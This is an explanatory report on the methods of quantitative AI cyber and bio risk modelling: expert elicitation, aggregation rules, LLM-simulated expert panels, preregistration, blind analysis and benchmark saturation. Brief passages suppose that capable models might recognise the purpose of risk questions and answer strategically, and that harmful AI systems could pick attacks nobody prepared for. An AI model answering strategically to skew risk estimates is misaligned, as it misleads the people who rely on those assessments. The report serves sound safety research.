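1. Investigate: each expert studies the risk model and background material alone, then gives a first estimate for every parameter, with written reasons.
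2. Discuss: the organisers collect the answers, show the group the trends and the median estimates, and lead a discussion of the biggest disagreements.
3. Estimate: each expert receives a summary of the discussion and privately gives a second estimate.
4. Aggregate: the organisers combine the second estimates mathematically and let the experts comment on the result.

For each estimate, the expert gives the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value and a best guess, and then states how confident she is, from 50 to 100 percent, that the true value lies in that range. Having experts choose a range first and then rate their confidence in it is meant to reduce overconfidence, because people asked directly for a 90 percent range tend to make it too narrow.

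The modeller then has to convert these ranges to a common level of confidence. Suppose an expert's lowest value is 10 percent, her highest is 40, her best guess is 20, and she is 70 percent confident. One simple method multiplies the distance from her best guess to each end of the range by 90/70, which gives a 90 percent range from about 7 to 46 percent. But if another expert's lowest value is 1 percent, his best guess is 5, and he is 50 percent confident, the same method puts the bottom of his range at −2.2 percent. SaferAI's beta distributions avoid negative values. The two methods give different upper tails, so the modeller has to name one in the specification.

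In the ransomware study, the nine experts made their 50 estimates per round in their own time, over weeks or months. Between the rounds, they met for an online workshop led by superforecasters, people with exceptional records of predicting events. The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities grew as the imagined AI system became more capable. This may be partly because a probability can't exceed 100 percent, while the number of attackers has no obvious limit.

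The team also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were far from the group's average, as someone aware of being in a minority might. The correlation varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, with an average of 0.38. Some experts therefore disagreed with their colleagues without being noticeably less sure. They may have been right, but this is a reason not to give experts extra weight just because their ranges are narrow.

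The number of rounds also needs to be set in advance. For the easiest puzzle in the pilot, one expert answered 75 percent at first and 30 percent after discussion. The average fell from 35 to 28 percent, largely because of that change, while the median stayed at 28 percent. Since the baseline was 25 percent, a team free to report the average from either round could have said that a weak AI system adds ten percentage points or only three.

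### Combining the answers

Suppose three experts estimate the chance that a ransomware group gets into a company's network with an AI system's help. They answer 2, 10 and 60 percent. The arithmetic mean is 24 percent and the median is 10 percent.

The third common rule is the geometric mean of odds. The modeller converts each probability *p* into odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), which gives 0.0204, 0.111 and 1.5. The cube root of their product is 0.150, which converts back to a probability of 13.1 percent using odds/(1 + odds). In the invented ransomware model with four steps and one entry route, each percentage point adds $2 million of expected damage.

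| Rule | Chance of getting in | Expected damage | Against the $25 million threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 24.0% | $48.0 million | Above |
| Geometric mean of odds | 13.1% | $26.1 million | Above |
| Median | 10.0% | $20.0 million | Below |

All three rules have respectable defenders. If each expert is equally likely to be right, the arithmetic mean is the correct probability to use in an expected total, but one very high answer can dominate it. The median is less affected by very high answers and by mistakes, but it would be the same if the third expert had said 11 percent instead of 60. The geometric mean of odds is sensitive to answers near zero. If the first expert had said 1 percent instead of 2, the combined answer would fall to 10.6 percent and the damage to $21.3 million, below the threshold. If she had said zero, the combined answer would be zero whatever the others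 said.

Dropping outliers can matter even more than the choice of aggregation rule. Without the 60 percent answer, the arithmetic mean is 6 percent and the damage is $12 million, compared with 35 percent and $70 million without the 2 percent answer. Always removing both the highest and lowest answers treats the two sides alike, but on a panel of three it leaves only the median.

The right rule also depends on how the result will be used. In the biorisk study, the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if AI gained several hypothetical abilities. The median is a good summary of what a typical expert believes, but someone calculating expected deaths would need the mean, which can be much higher if a few experts give very high estimates.

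SaferAI's simulation draws experts at random with equal probability, so its average for a single question is the arithmetic mean of the experts' estimates. This gives every expert the same weight, however good or bad their judgment.

### Weighting experts by test questions

Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed the best-known alternative to equal weights. In his method, experts answer the real questions and perhaps ten test questions from their own field. The organisers know the answers to the test questions, or will soon, but the experts don't. For each question, an expert gives a low, middle and high value (the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles).

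If an expert judges her uncertainty well, the truth should fall below her low value 5 percent of the time, between her low and middle values 45 percent, between her middle and high values 45 percent, and above her high value 5 percent. Her calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. A separate information score is higher when her ranges are narrower. Her weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, or zero if her calibration score is below a cutoff.

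Imagine two experts who answer ten test questions. For Ana, the truth falls into the four bands 1, 4, 4 and 1 times, which gives a calibration score of 0.83. For Ben, it falls into them 2, 3, 2 and 3 times. Half the true answers are outside his ranges, and he scores 0.014. With a cutoff of 0.05, Ben's opinion doesn't count. If the organisers then decide that two of the questions where the truth was above his range were unfair and remove them, his score rises to 0.19 and his opinion counts again.

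Before scoring anyone, the organisers have to fix the test questions, the source of the correct answers, the scoring formula, and the cutoff or the rule for setting it. Cooke's method often sets the cutoff at whatever level makes the combined panel perform best on the test questions. A specification can use this rule because anyone can apply it, even though nobody knows the cutoff in advance.

Suitable test questions are hard to find for AI risk. An expert who knows how many victims paid a ransom last year may be no better than others at predicting what criminals could do with an AI system that doesn't exist yet. Questions about the results of unpublished uplift studies would be closer to what experts are asked to estimate, but there are few such studies. SaferAI gave its experts simple calibration exercises as training and did not use them to set weights. With so few suitable questions,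 weighting experts equally is probably safer for now.

### Using reviewers to catch errors

In SaferAI's check on its baseline reviews, the reviewer objected to all three false values among the twelve, but only mildly to two of them. The team had raised the most likely success rate for running malicious code from 50 to 85 percent, and he called the figures "probably a little high" and suggested 60. He said a second estimate, raised from 70 to 90 percent, also felt a little high. He disagreed more clearly with the third, which the team had cut from 90 to 25 percent.

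A reviewer who notices only half of such errors would still catch all three one time in eight, and one who objects to every value would always catch them. SaferAI published his comments on the three false values but not on the other nine, so readers can't tell whether he also objected to genuine estimates. His suggestion of 60 percent may also show anchoring, since it lies between the original figure and the false one.

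A more informative test would give several reviewers different false values without warning them about a particular scenario. It would also count objections to genuine estimates. The specification should also include a rule for handling objections. SaferAI typically accepted its reviewers' changes, which is workable if the team does so whether the changes raise or lower the total.

### How the nuclear industry handled expert judgment

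The nuclear industry spent decades on these problems, partly because its first attempt went badly. According to SaferAI's *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, the 1975 reactor study drew intense criticism, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission partly rejected its findings in 1979. The commission's next major study, NUREG-1150, estimated the risks of severe accidents at five US plants. Reviewers criticised how the 1987 draft used expert judgment, so the team adopted a more formal procedure before publishing the final version in 1990.

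The team set up panels for the most uncertain questions and trained the experts in probability and common biases. The experts then prepared their own analyses, presented them to one another and gave their estimates in individual interviews. The team combined the answers with equal weights.

NUREG-1150 gave its experts more control over structure than SaferAI does. Analysts suggested ways to break a question into parts, but each expert could change that breakdown or create a new one. The analysts then combined each expert's numbers using that expert's own structure. The team still decided which quantities it needed and how they fitted into the overall model.

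An AI risk modeller could copy this arrangement by fixing the quantity to estimate and the rule for combining answers, while letting each expert record a private decomposition before giving any numbers. The modeller would then have less opportunity to choose a convenient formula, and differences between the experts' structures would show up in the spread of results. This approach would take more of the experts' time, and incorporating a new benchmark score into nine structures would be harder than incorporating it into one.

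Earthquake risk provided a second lesson. In the late 1980s, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the Electric Power Research Institute both estimated earthquake hazards at nuclear sites in the central and eastern United States, and their average results differed widely for many sites. In the Livermore study, a single expert on ground motion strongly affected the average. US agencies and the industry set up the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC), which concluded in 1997 that many of the main pitfalls lay in how such studies were run rather than in the science.

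The SSHAC guidelines describe four levels of study, from a small team reviewing the literature to a full panel of experts led by a facilitator. At every level, the goal is to represent the range of views that well-informed specialists would hold if they had all done the study. Experts may argue for a theory they favour, but they must evaluate all the theories impartially when they give their estimates. At the highest level, experts build their own logic trees, diagrams that show competing theories as weighted branches, so they can disagree about structure as well as numbers.

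The SSHAC guidelines aim for equal weights but let the facilitator depart from them if one expert's view would badly distort the picture of what specialists think. This discretion would have helped with the Livermore outlier, but it also lets one person change the result after seeing the answers. As a safeguard, SSHAC has peer reviewers follow the study as it happens instead of reading only the final report. An AI risk team could give its reviewers the same role and require the facilitator to report the equal-weight result alongside any adjusted one.

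### Simulated experts

If the total looks wrong, a modeller is unlikely to ask nine specialists for another 50 estimates each, but can rerun a panel of experts played by a large language model (LLM) in a morning. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) describes LLM panels as cheap enough to use widely, fast enough to keep up with new threats and easy to audit. All of that is true if the modeller keeps every run. But the low cost also makes it easy to run many versions and report one, like a researcher who checks 20 outcomes and reports only the significant one.

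The table shows the choices SaferAI made for its simulated panel and what a specification would need to fix.

| Choice | SaferAI's simulated panel | What to fix |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Exact version and dates of use |
| Prompts | One prompt to analyse the benchmark task, another to estimate the parameter | Full text, including all background data |
| Expert profiles | Five cybersecurity professionals with different backgrounds | Full text of every profile |
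| Temperature (how random the output is) | 1.0 | This and any other output settings |
| Number of runs | One per profile | The number, with every run saved |
| Faulty or implausible answers | One human expert reviewed all the uplift values | Grounds for rejection and number of retries |
| Combination | Arithmetic mean, in the methodology paper | The rule and any weights |

Small details in the prompts could affect the estimates. SaferAI tells the model that it has "historically" been overconfident, which may widen its ranges. An earlier study used 50 profiles from many professions, but SaferAI chose five detailed ones from cybersecurity to save time and money. Either set of profiles is reasonable, and a modeller could try both in an afternoon.

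For the ransomware scenario, SaferAI compared the simulated panel with its nine human experts. The simulated probability estimates were within 6 percent of the human ones on average and never more than 15 percent away. The simulated quantity estimates were often lower than the human ones, by as much as 70 percent. These gaps multiply, so if the number of attackers, attempts per attacker and damage per attack are each half the human estimate, the total is an eighth of the human total. The two panels' estimates of how much AI increases total risk differed by more than a factor of ten in some cases.

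The simulated experts also agreed with one another more than the humans did, perhaps because the five profiles were too similar. They sometimes predicted less uplift from a more capable AI system, which makes no sense if the more capable system can do everything the weaker one can. SaferAI found that a second round did little to improve their answers, so it used only one round.

In another comparison, the simulated estimates closely followed one of two human groups. Such a match offers limited reassurance when the human groups disagree. A modeller could adjust the prompts until the simulated panel matched whichever group gave the preferred answer, then call the match validation. The modeller should state in the specification, in advance, which human answers will be used for comparison and how close the match must be.

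Jackson and colleagues mention promising work in which simulated experts' estimates correlate highly with those of humans. But estimates can correlate highly without being close, and a panel whose every estimate was half the human figure would correlate perfectly. The paper also points out that the method is circular, because the risk is estimated by the same class of system that creates it. More capable models might recognise the purpose of the questions and answer strategically. Policymakers may trust simulated estimates less than human ones even when both are equally accurate. The paper recommends combining simulated estimates with human oversight.

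The case for registering this kind of work in advance comes from a neighbouring field, behavioural experiments that use LLMs as participants. To show how much the setup matters, Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, tested whether LLMs are prone to anchoring in 2,430 versions of one experiment. The versions combined nine models, three system prompts, three distances between the anchor and a reasonable answer, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers.

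On the scale she used, zero means no anchoring and people typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. The LLMs' results ranged from below zero to above one. A researcher could therefore have reported that LLMs resemble people, that they don't anchor at all, or that they move away from the anchor. Some of this spread may reflect real differences between models and questions rather than arbitrary choices by the researcher. But a reader who saw only one of these results wouldn't know the others existed.

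Economists who simulate people with LLMs have questioned whether preregistration is worthwhile when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that the low price is the reason to preregister, because cost no longer limits how many versions a researcher tries. Publishing the code doesn't solve this problem, because it lets others repeat the final version but doesn't show them the versions the researcher abandoned.

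Vaccaro's proposed template requires the exact model version, the full prompts, the output settings, rules for handling refusals and malformed answers, and the number of prompts and models the researcher tried beforehand. This last item matters most for a simulated panel, since a modeller could run 50 versions in private, pick one and register it the next day. She accepts that a researcher can lie about this, though a written statement makes the lie riskier.

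A risk modeller could go further and commit to running the frozen prompts on a model that its developer hasn't released yet, so that nobody could have tried them on it beforehand. But earlier comparisons with human experts might not hold for the new model, so the modeller would have to repeat at least one of them, using human answers collected before the run.

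## Freezing the plan and keeping the result hidden until the end

A team can write a precise specification and still spoil it by working in the wrong order. If it calculates a total and only then asks critics about the structure, it already knows what each suggestion would do to the result. This order is safer:

| Stage | What the team does | What this can catch |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Exploratory modelling | Builds rough versions from its own guesses and keeps them all | Steps nobody can estimate, missing routes, vague questions |
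| 2. Outside criticism | Shows the structure, without totals, to people who didn't build it | Blind spots and one-sided choices |
| 3. Trial run | Runs the whole calculation on made-up numbers | Faulty code, wrong units, formulas that don't match the text |
| 4. Freeze | Dates and deposits the specification and the code | Later changes that nobody recorded |
| 5. Elicitation | Questions the experts under the written protocol | Misread questions |
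| 6. Planned calculation | Checks the inputs for errors, then runs the frozen code once | Data-entry mistakes |
| 7. Publication | Publishes the total, whatever it is | Gaps between the plan and the result, which readers can now look for |

### Criticism before the freeze

Late criticism creates extra work because the experts' answers apply only to the structure they were asked about. If a critic persuades the team to merge two steps after the elicitation, the team has to question the panel again. Late criticism is also easier to bias toward a preferred result. A critic who knows that the total is $20 million and the threshold is $25 million can work out which suggestions would push the total over the threshold, and so can the team deciding whether to accept them.

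Silberzahn and Uhlmann, in *Many Hands Make Tight Work* (2015), describe a way to criticise methods without knowing the results. They gave 29 research teams the same football data and asked whether referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players. The organisers then circulated anonymous descriptions of every team's method and asked the researchers to rate them all and comment on three in depth. Teams could revise their methods before anyone shared results, but each team had presumably seen its own results by then. A risk modelling team can avoid this problem by asking for criticism before it has any expert answers.

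Twenty of the 29 teams found a statistically significant link. The estimates ranged from a slight tendency in the opposite direction to a very strong effect. The researchers never agreed on the best method, though they considered some less defensible than others. Criticism of a risk model may likewise eliminate the weak structures but leave several good ones to register.

### A trial run on made-up numbers

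Crüwell and Evans recommend a test called parameter recovery. The researcher picks parameter values, simulates data from them, runs the planned analysis on the simulated data and checks whether it returns the original values. If it doesn't, the results from the real data won't be very informative.

A risk model also allows simpler tests, because the team can work out some answers by hand. In the invented ransomware model, 50 groups each make 40 attempts a year and each success costs $500,000. The annual loss must be $1 billion if every step always succeeds, and zero if any required step has no chance of succeeding. The team can also invent nine experts who all give the same narrow ranges. If the final spread comes out wide, the code is adding uncertainty that no expert expressed.

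The made-up numbers used in the trial run should look nothing like the expected ones, or the run will preview the result. Drawing every probability at random between 0 and 1 is enough. Physicists do something similar when they develop an analysis on a simulated signal, as Edge's *Blind Analysis* describes.

Once the code passes, the team can freeze it along with the text. Crüwell and Evans say that posting well-documented code before an analysis could count as a minimal preregistration, but other people struggle to interpret code posted without the reasoning behind the model.

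### How physicists hide their results

In 1932 the physicist Frank Dunnington measured the ratio of the electron's charge to its mass. The calculation needed the exact angle between two parts of his apparatus, so he asked his machinist to make it close to 340 degrees, but not exactly that. He couldn't work out his result until he learned the true angle. He did this because he thought experimenters could easily "unconsciously work toward a certain value".

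*Blind Analysis in Nuclear and Particle Physics* (Klein and Roodman, 2005) describes a bias in which a researcher looks for mistakes until the result agrees with what she expected, and then stops looking. Klein and Roodman think this is probably the most common bias in their field. They also compared past measurements of four quantities, such as the lifetime of the neutron, with the averages published before each measurement. The measurements tended to lie closer to those earlier averages than to the values accepted in 2004. Researchers who stopped at the expected answer would produce this pattern, but so would laboratories that shared a faulty technique.

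Small adjustments can add up to a different conclusion. Klein and Roodman calculate that a physicist who makes ten choices about which data to keep, each biased by 1 percent, can turn random noise into an apparently strong signal. The ransomware model has seven numbers: the number of groups, the number of attempts, four chances of success and the damage. Raising each by 3.3 percent, a change no reviewer would object to, lifts the total from $20 million to $25.1 million, just over the threshold.

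Physicists now prevent this with blind analysis, which means hiding the result, or part of the data, until the analysis is finished. The KTeV experiment shows how it works. In the 1990s its researchers set out to measure a tiny difference between the behaviour of matter and antimatter in the decay of particles called kaons. Two earlier experiments disagreed with each other, and theorists' predictions ran from a few units to perhaps 15, where one unit is a ten-thousandth. The researchers therefore had several values they might have drifted toward. Their software never showed them the measured value. It showed:

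displayed value = s × measured value + C

The computer randomly set *s* to 1 or −1. It also chose a random *C*, usually within about 60 units of zero, a much wider range than the predictions covered. If the measured value was 20, *s* was −1 and *C* was 35, the screen showed 15. If a correction then raised the measured value to 22, the screen showed 13. The team could see that the correction had moved the result by two units, but not in which direction, or whether it had brought the result closer to anyone's prediction.

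KTeV had to remove the hidden sign early to evaluate some of the errors, but it kept the hidden offset until a week before it announced the result. The figure it published in 1999 was 28 units, well above the predictions. Its final analysis, in 2011, lowered this to about 19. Klein and Roodman stress that blinding addresses only the influence of the experimenter's expectations, so ordinary mistakes can remain.

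### Masking a risk estimate

*Flexible Yet Fair*, a post on the psychology blog Bayesian Spectacles, points out that blinding requires a data manager who hides the outcome and a separate analyst who designs the analysis. In a risk model, the data manager could draw a secret factor between 0.1 and 10 and multiply every displayed total by it. With a factor of 3.4, a total of $20 million appears as $68 million. The modeller can fix a fault in the code and see that the total changed by a tenth, without knowing whether the true total is above or below $25 million.

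This mask is easier to get around than KTeV's was. Anyone who has the formula and the experts' answers can calculate the unmasked total, so the data manager has to keep the answers as well. The baseline and the AI-assisted total need separate factors, because a shared factor would cancel out when someone divides one total by the other to get the uplift. Hiding the sign would not help, since everyone knows that a higher chance of success means more damage. The mask hides the distance to the threshold but not the direction of a change, so the modeller should also have to write down the reason for each correction before making it.

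Splitting the work between groups can also keep the result hidden. Klein and Roodman describe an experiment on the magnetism of the muon, a heavy relative of the electron, in which the result depended on two frequencies. A different group measured each frequency, so neither could calculate the result alone. In the ransomware model, one group could estimate the number of attempts while another estimated the chances of success and the damage. They would combine their figures only when both had finished.

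Experts are harder to blind because each can multiply her own answers to get a result. Giving every expert only a few of the questions would prevent that, but the team could no longer keep each person's answers together in the simulation, as SaferAI does. It is probably better to let experts work out their own results and hide only the panel's combined result. SaferAI's protocol also invites experts to comment on the combined result. This does no harm if the team publishes the comments next to the estimate without changing the estimate.

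Masking also allows some flexibility that a frozen plan doesn't. A modeller may not know which distribution suits the experts' answers until they arrive. If the specification permits it, she can choose one after looking at masked answers, because she still can't see how the choice affects the total.

MacCoun and Perlmutter (2015), a psychologist and a physicist, want other sciences to adopt blind analysis but see two obstacles. It is technically difficult to hide the result while keeping the features of the data that analysts need, and few people will volunteer for a method that makes the answer they want harder to reach. A regulator could motivate them by requiring blind analysis. MacCoun and Perlmutter also say that researchers should test how well different blinding methods work, and AI risk modelling needs such a test as much as any field.

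### Finding mistakes without seeing the total

An absurd total can reveal an error in the inputs. Suppose someone types 80 instead of 0.8 for the chance of encrypting the files. The total becomes $2 billion, twice what it would be if every attempt succeeded. Anyone who saw that figure would look for the error, but if the total is hidden, the error could go unnoticed.

The team can plan an error check to run before the unmasking. The data manager applies it to the real values and reports only whether each test passed:

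- Every probability lies between 0 and 1, and every expert's lowest value is below her highest.
- The total is no larger than it would be if every attempt succeeded.
- Someone who didn't enter the answers has compared them with the original forms.
- A second programmer, working only from the specification, gets the same masked total.

The last test works only if both programmers use the same secret factor. Klein and Roodman likewise suggest that rival groups within one experiment start with different hidden numbers and switch to a common one when they are ready to compare results.

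These tests would catch the mistyped 80. They can also catch mistakes that cancel out. If someone types 500 groups instead of 50, and 5 percent instead of 50 percent for gaining administrator rights, the total is still $20 million. A team that investigates only surprising totals would miss both mistakes.

Blinding can also conceal something that nobody thought to check for. Klein and Roodman quote a physicist whose team was searching for a rare decay and had assumed, from an earlier experiment, that it happened less than once in a million times. After the team heard that another laboratory had found it at about one in ten thousand, the physicist looked at the team's data again and saw a signal that had been visible since the first day. *Blinding Strategies* (Loer, 2019) shows a cluster of unexpected background events in a region that dark matter physicists often hide. Klein and Roodman's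 remedy is to leave part of the data open. A team with nine attack scenarios could calculate one openly, label it exploratory and keep the other eight masked.

Large physics collaborations can also require a wider group to approve the unmasking, which gives colleagues a reason to review the work before the result can influence their judgment. Klein and Roodman report that blinding slowed analyses only because people checked their work more carefully before unmasking.

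If the total still turns out to be wrong, the team doesn't have to stand by it. Klein and Roodman don't think a blind analysis obliges anyone to publish an answer they know is mistaken, but they want researchers to state what they changed after seeing the result. A group at the University of California, Irvine, that tested Newton's law of gravity went further by publishing its blind result first and the improved analysis later, so readers could compare the two.

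### What the team already knew

A mask hides the new total, but most AI risk modellers have read earlier estimates and can guess roughly where theirs will fall. Physicists searching for the Higgs boson had a similar problem. By the end of 2011 they had seen hints of a particle at a particular mass, so they hid part of the new data while they prepared the analysis, according to Symmetry's *the facts and nothing but the facts*.

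A risk modeller can keep new expert answers hidden until the plan is frozen, but can't do the same with published statistics that the team has already read. Psychologists face the same difficulty when they register a new analysis of old data. Those who use Crüwell and Evans's template describe the existing data instead of a plan for collecting it, and state everything they already know about it. If they later correct a mistake in the plan, they add whatever they have learned about the data since. On the Open Science Framework's standard form, researchers choose one of five descriptions of their data, ranging from data that doesn't exist yet to data they have already analysed.

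A risk model mixes these situations, so its builders should disclose what they know input by input. The entries below are invented.

| Item | Disclosure at the freeze |
|---|---|
| Experts' estimates | None exist. Two people rehearsed the questions, and neither will join the panel. |
| Number of groups | We took the figure of 50 from a police report that we read before choosing the structure. |
| Our earlier totals | We ran 14 exploratory versions, which gave between $9 million and $70 million. |
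| Other people's totals | All of us had read a published estimate of $30 million. |
| Our expectations | Before the freeze, the three of us privately guessed $15 million, $20 million and $45 million. |

Recording the guesses takes almost no effort. If the final total is $19 million, readers can see that it agrees with what two of the builders already believed, and may treat it as weaker independent evidence than a total of $90 million from the same team would be.

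Freezing the plan and hiding the result both depend on the researcher's honesty. Crüwell and Evans accept that someone could analyse existing data, write the plan afterwards and pass it off as a preregistration. They think the purpose of preregistration is to keep researchers from fooling themselves, and that it shouldn't try to stop fraud.

### Keeping scenario writers apart from estimators

The people who write a scenario may be the wrong people to judge how likely it is, because they have spent weeks making it plausible and a low probability would make their work look less important. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving the writing and the estimating to different groups. One group writes detailed stories of AI catastrophes. Insurance underwriters, who price risks for a living, then estimate each story's probability and cost. An agency combines the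 estimates, publishes an updated figure and commissions the next story.

The idea comes from a US programme for terrorism insurance, which sends insurers a description of an invented attack and asks what it would cost them. In one scenario, a car bomb containing 100 pounds of TNT and radioactive caesium explodes on a particular street corner in Atlanta, with the wind blowing to the northeast. The insurers didn't write the scenario, so they have no stake in people believing it.

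Carpenter and colleagues argue that this separation lets underwriters approach a frightening story sceptically and give it a low frequency. They haven't tested the claim. In their mathematical model, they assume that the two groups work independently, and in the favourable case they also assume that the underwriters' errors shrink as the imagined disaster gets bigger. They also consider the opposite case, in which the underwriters are as anxious as the writers. An inflated estimate can then push the total over a regulator's threshold, especially in the early rounds, when there are few other estimates to dilute it.

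Detailed stories create another difficulty, because every added detail makes the exact story less likely. The insurers need the street corner and the wind direction to calculate losses, but the chance of that bomb on that corner is practically zero. A radioactive bomb somewhere in an American city is more likely. Estimators need to know which class of events a scenario stands for, so the specification should define it.

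SaferAI only partly separates choosing scenarios from estimating parameters, since the team that chose the scenarios also estimated the baselines. That team picked scenarios because it expected AI to make a difference in them. Under full separation, other people would estimate the baselines. Estimators would still need to be able to ask what a scenario means. They could ask in writing, with the answers sent to the whole panel, so that the scenario writers wouldn't have a chance to argue for their story.

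### Registering a model that could help attackers

A public specification for a biological attack model might list the steps an attacker has to complete. The team can instead keep the specification secret and publish its cryptographic hash, which lets them prove later that the document hasn't changed. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns any file into a string of 64 characters. Changing one comma in the file produces a completely different string, and nobody has publicly shown a practical way to recover the file from the string or to make a second file that produces the same string.

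On the day of the freeze, the team adds a long random string to the specification file, calculates the file's hash, and publishes the hash with a short public summary. Without the random string, an outsider could guess the contents of a short, predictable document and test each guess against the hash. Later, a regulator who is allowed to read the specification calculates the hash again. If the two hashes match, the file has not changed since the freeze.

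A hash doesn't prove that a team committed to only one model structure. The team could publish the hashes of twelve structures and later reveal the one with the most convenient total. It could also lose the hashed file or refuse to produce it. Depositing the sealed file with an outside body solves both problems if that body accepts only one specification per model, numbers every deposit and opens each one on a date fixed in advance.

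The hash can also help prove the order of events, which Crüwell and Evans say needs methods beyond ordinary preregistration. If the team uses the hash to set the order of each expert's questions, the experts' own copies of the questionnaire will show that the specification existed before they answered.

Participants in the 2026 workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe wanted access to depend on each reader's security clearance and legal mandate. For the ransomware model, the public summary could give the question, the threshold, the elicitation protocol and the fact that four steps combine by AND. Trusted technical bodies could also see the steps themselves, and a regulator could see the parameter values as well. The right division depends on the subject. MITRE already publishes the general steps of a cyber attack, so hiding them achieves little, but in biology the list of steps may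 be the most dangerous part of the model.

Carpenter and colleagues give another reason for secrecy. They suggest hiding some scenarios from AI systems with harmful aims, because such a system might avoid the attacks people have prepared for and choose one that nobody has described. They accept that this would also make it harder for people to share and combine what they know.

Someone has to hold the sealed files. Workshop participants wanted a trusted body, outside both government and industry, for sharing information about AI risks. They wanted it to resemble NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which was set up because companies hesitated to report directly to regulators. They also raised the question of liability. If a company has no safeguard in place when it deposits a detailed account of how its AI system could cause a disaster, the account could later be used against it in court.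 Participants suggested legal protection for disclosures made in good faith, since without it a company may be safest never writing the scenario down.

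## Revising a frozen model when new AI evidence arrives

Suppose the ransomware modeller freezes a specification in January and publishes an estimate of $20 million, below the regulator's $25 million threshold. In April a company releases a much stronger AI system. The estimate will soon be out of date if the modeller leaves it alone. But rebuilding the model reopens every choice the freeze had settled, and the modeller would now make those choices knowing both the old total and the threshold.

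How bad this is depends on how much of the response the modeller wrote down in January. An indicator mapping may already give a parameter's new value, in which case anyone can look it up. The specification may also include a branch, which is a second structure with a condition for switching to it. If neither covers the new evidence, the modeller has to amend the structure without a plan. The examples below are invented.

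| Response | What the modeller fixed before the evidence | Ransomware example | Choices still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mapped update | A parameter value for each benchmark level | The new AI system solves harder hacking tasks, so the chance of getting in rises from 10 to 12 percent | Which test result to enter |
| Planned branch | A second structure, its parameters and a condition for using it | Police link 20 attacks in one quarter to people with no hacking background, so the model adds a group of novices | Whether the evidence meets the condition |
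| Unplanned amendment | At most, a procedure for amending | Novices start attacking and the specification doesn't mention them | Nearly everything, including when to act |

Branches add work for experts, who have to estimate parameters for versions that the team may never use. Five yes-or-no conditions that can occur in any combination give 32 versions of the model. A team can probably manage only two or three branches, so it should use them for the assumptions it trusts least.

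### A rule written before the AI system exists

To build its mappings, SaferAI asks experts how likely an event would be, such as a criminal group getting into a network, if an AI system could do every task up to the difficulty of a given benchmark task and nothing harder. Murray and colleagues then draw a line through the experts' answers to cover the levels in between. They encourage experts to consider what else a system with that much skill could do, since no criminal needs to solve the benchmark task itself.

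The experts answer before the system exists, so they can't favor a particular company's product, and the team can't look for more agreeable experts after a launch. The mapping also makes predictions that could turn out to be wrong. One of SaferAI's models predicts many more ransomware attacks per group once AI systems master BountyBench, and Murray and colleagues expect a rise large enough for threat intelligence firms to notice. If systems reach that level and attacks don't rise as predicted, the team has a reason, announced in advance, to revise the model.

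A mapping can still leave open how to treat a system that scores between the levels the experts assessed. Suppose they put the chance of getting in at 12 percent for a system that solves half the tasks and 15 percent for one that solves three quarters, and a new system solves 60 percent. A straight line between the two estimates gives 12 + (10/25 × 3), or 13.2 percent, and expected damage of $26.4 million. Using the estimate for the last level the system has fully reached gives 12 percent and $24 million, which is on the other side of the threshold.

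An AI system may fail an easy task and pass a hard one, so its score doesn't translate directly into a difficulty level below which it solves every task, and Murray and colleagues had to approximate one. Their report gives Claude Sonnet 4.5's Cybench score as 60 percent in one place and 55 percent in another. They used the lower figure to choose the task that represents the best AI of late 2025.

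The score depends on who runs the test and how hard they try. David Slater, co-founder of the security firm Armadin, says in Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) that the firm's AI agents surpassed every public cyber benchmark within four weeks, with extra training and human expertise. A criminal group might make a similar effort or none at all. The specification therefore has to fix the version of the AI system, the tools it gets, the number of attempts per task and the organisation whose result counts.

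The rules for revising a frozen model should also cover corrections to old scores. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview says that its Cybench results may differ from earlier ones because the company found that its grader had marked some correct answers as wrong. Such a correction can raise a risk estimate even though no AI system has changed.

### When the benchmark runs out

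SaferAI chose Cybench in 2025 partly because the best systems still scored well below the maximum. In May 2024 OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 12.5 percent of the tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, solved about 20 percent, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 55 or 60 percent that autumn. In April 2026, four months after SaferAI published its models, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had solved all 35 challenges it was tested on, in all ten trials of each. The company called the benchmark "no longer sufficiently informative" about the most capable models.

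Slater told Axios that by the last quarter of 2025 his company, Armadin, already considered public cyber benchmarks "totally saturated". SaferAI ran its final simulations in October 2025 using the much lower scores that AI developers and benchmark teams had published. Both Slater's claim and the published scores could be accurate, because Armadin had tuned its agents for the benchmarks.

The mapping covers a perfect score, because SaferAI asked its experts about a system that can do everything on the benchmark. But it assigns the same value to every stronger system. In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested three OpenAI models on its hardest cyber range, a simulated network that an AI system has to break into by itself. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026).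 If all three got full marks on Cybench, SaferAI's mapping would assign them the same value despite this difference.

Once a benchmark is saturated, the mapped value is best read as a lower bound, assuming that more skill means more risk. Even this bound can fail because developers sometimes train on benchmark data, as Murray and colleagues note. A system that has seen the answers may score 100 percent without having the skills the experts imagined.

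It is also hard to say exactly when a benchmark is saturated. CyberGym tests whether an AI system can use descriptions of 1,507 known software flaws to crash the programs that contain them. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes CyberGym as probably saturated already, although Mythos Preview scored 83 percent. The instructions don't make clear that only the described flaw counts, and the best systems cause a crash at least 95 percent of the time when any flaw is allowed. A specification that retires a benchmark at an official score of 95 percent might never retire CyberGym.

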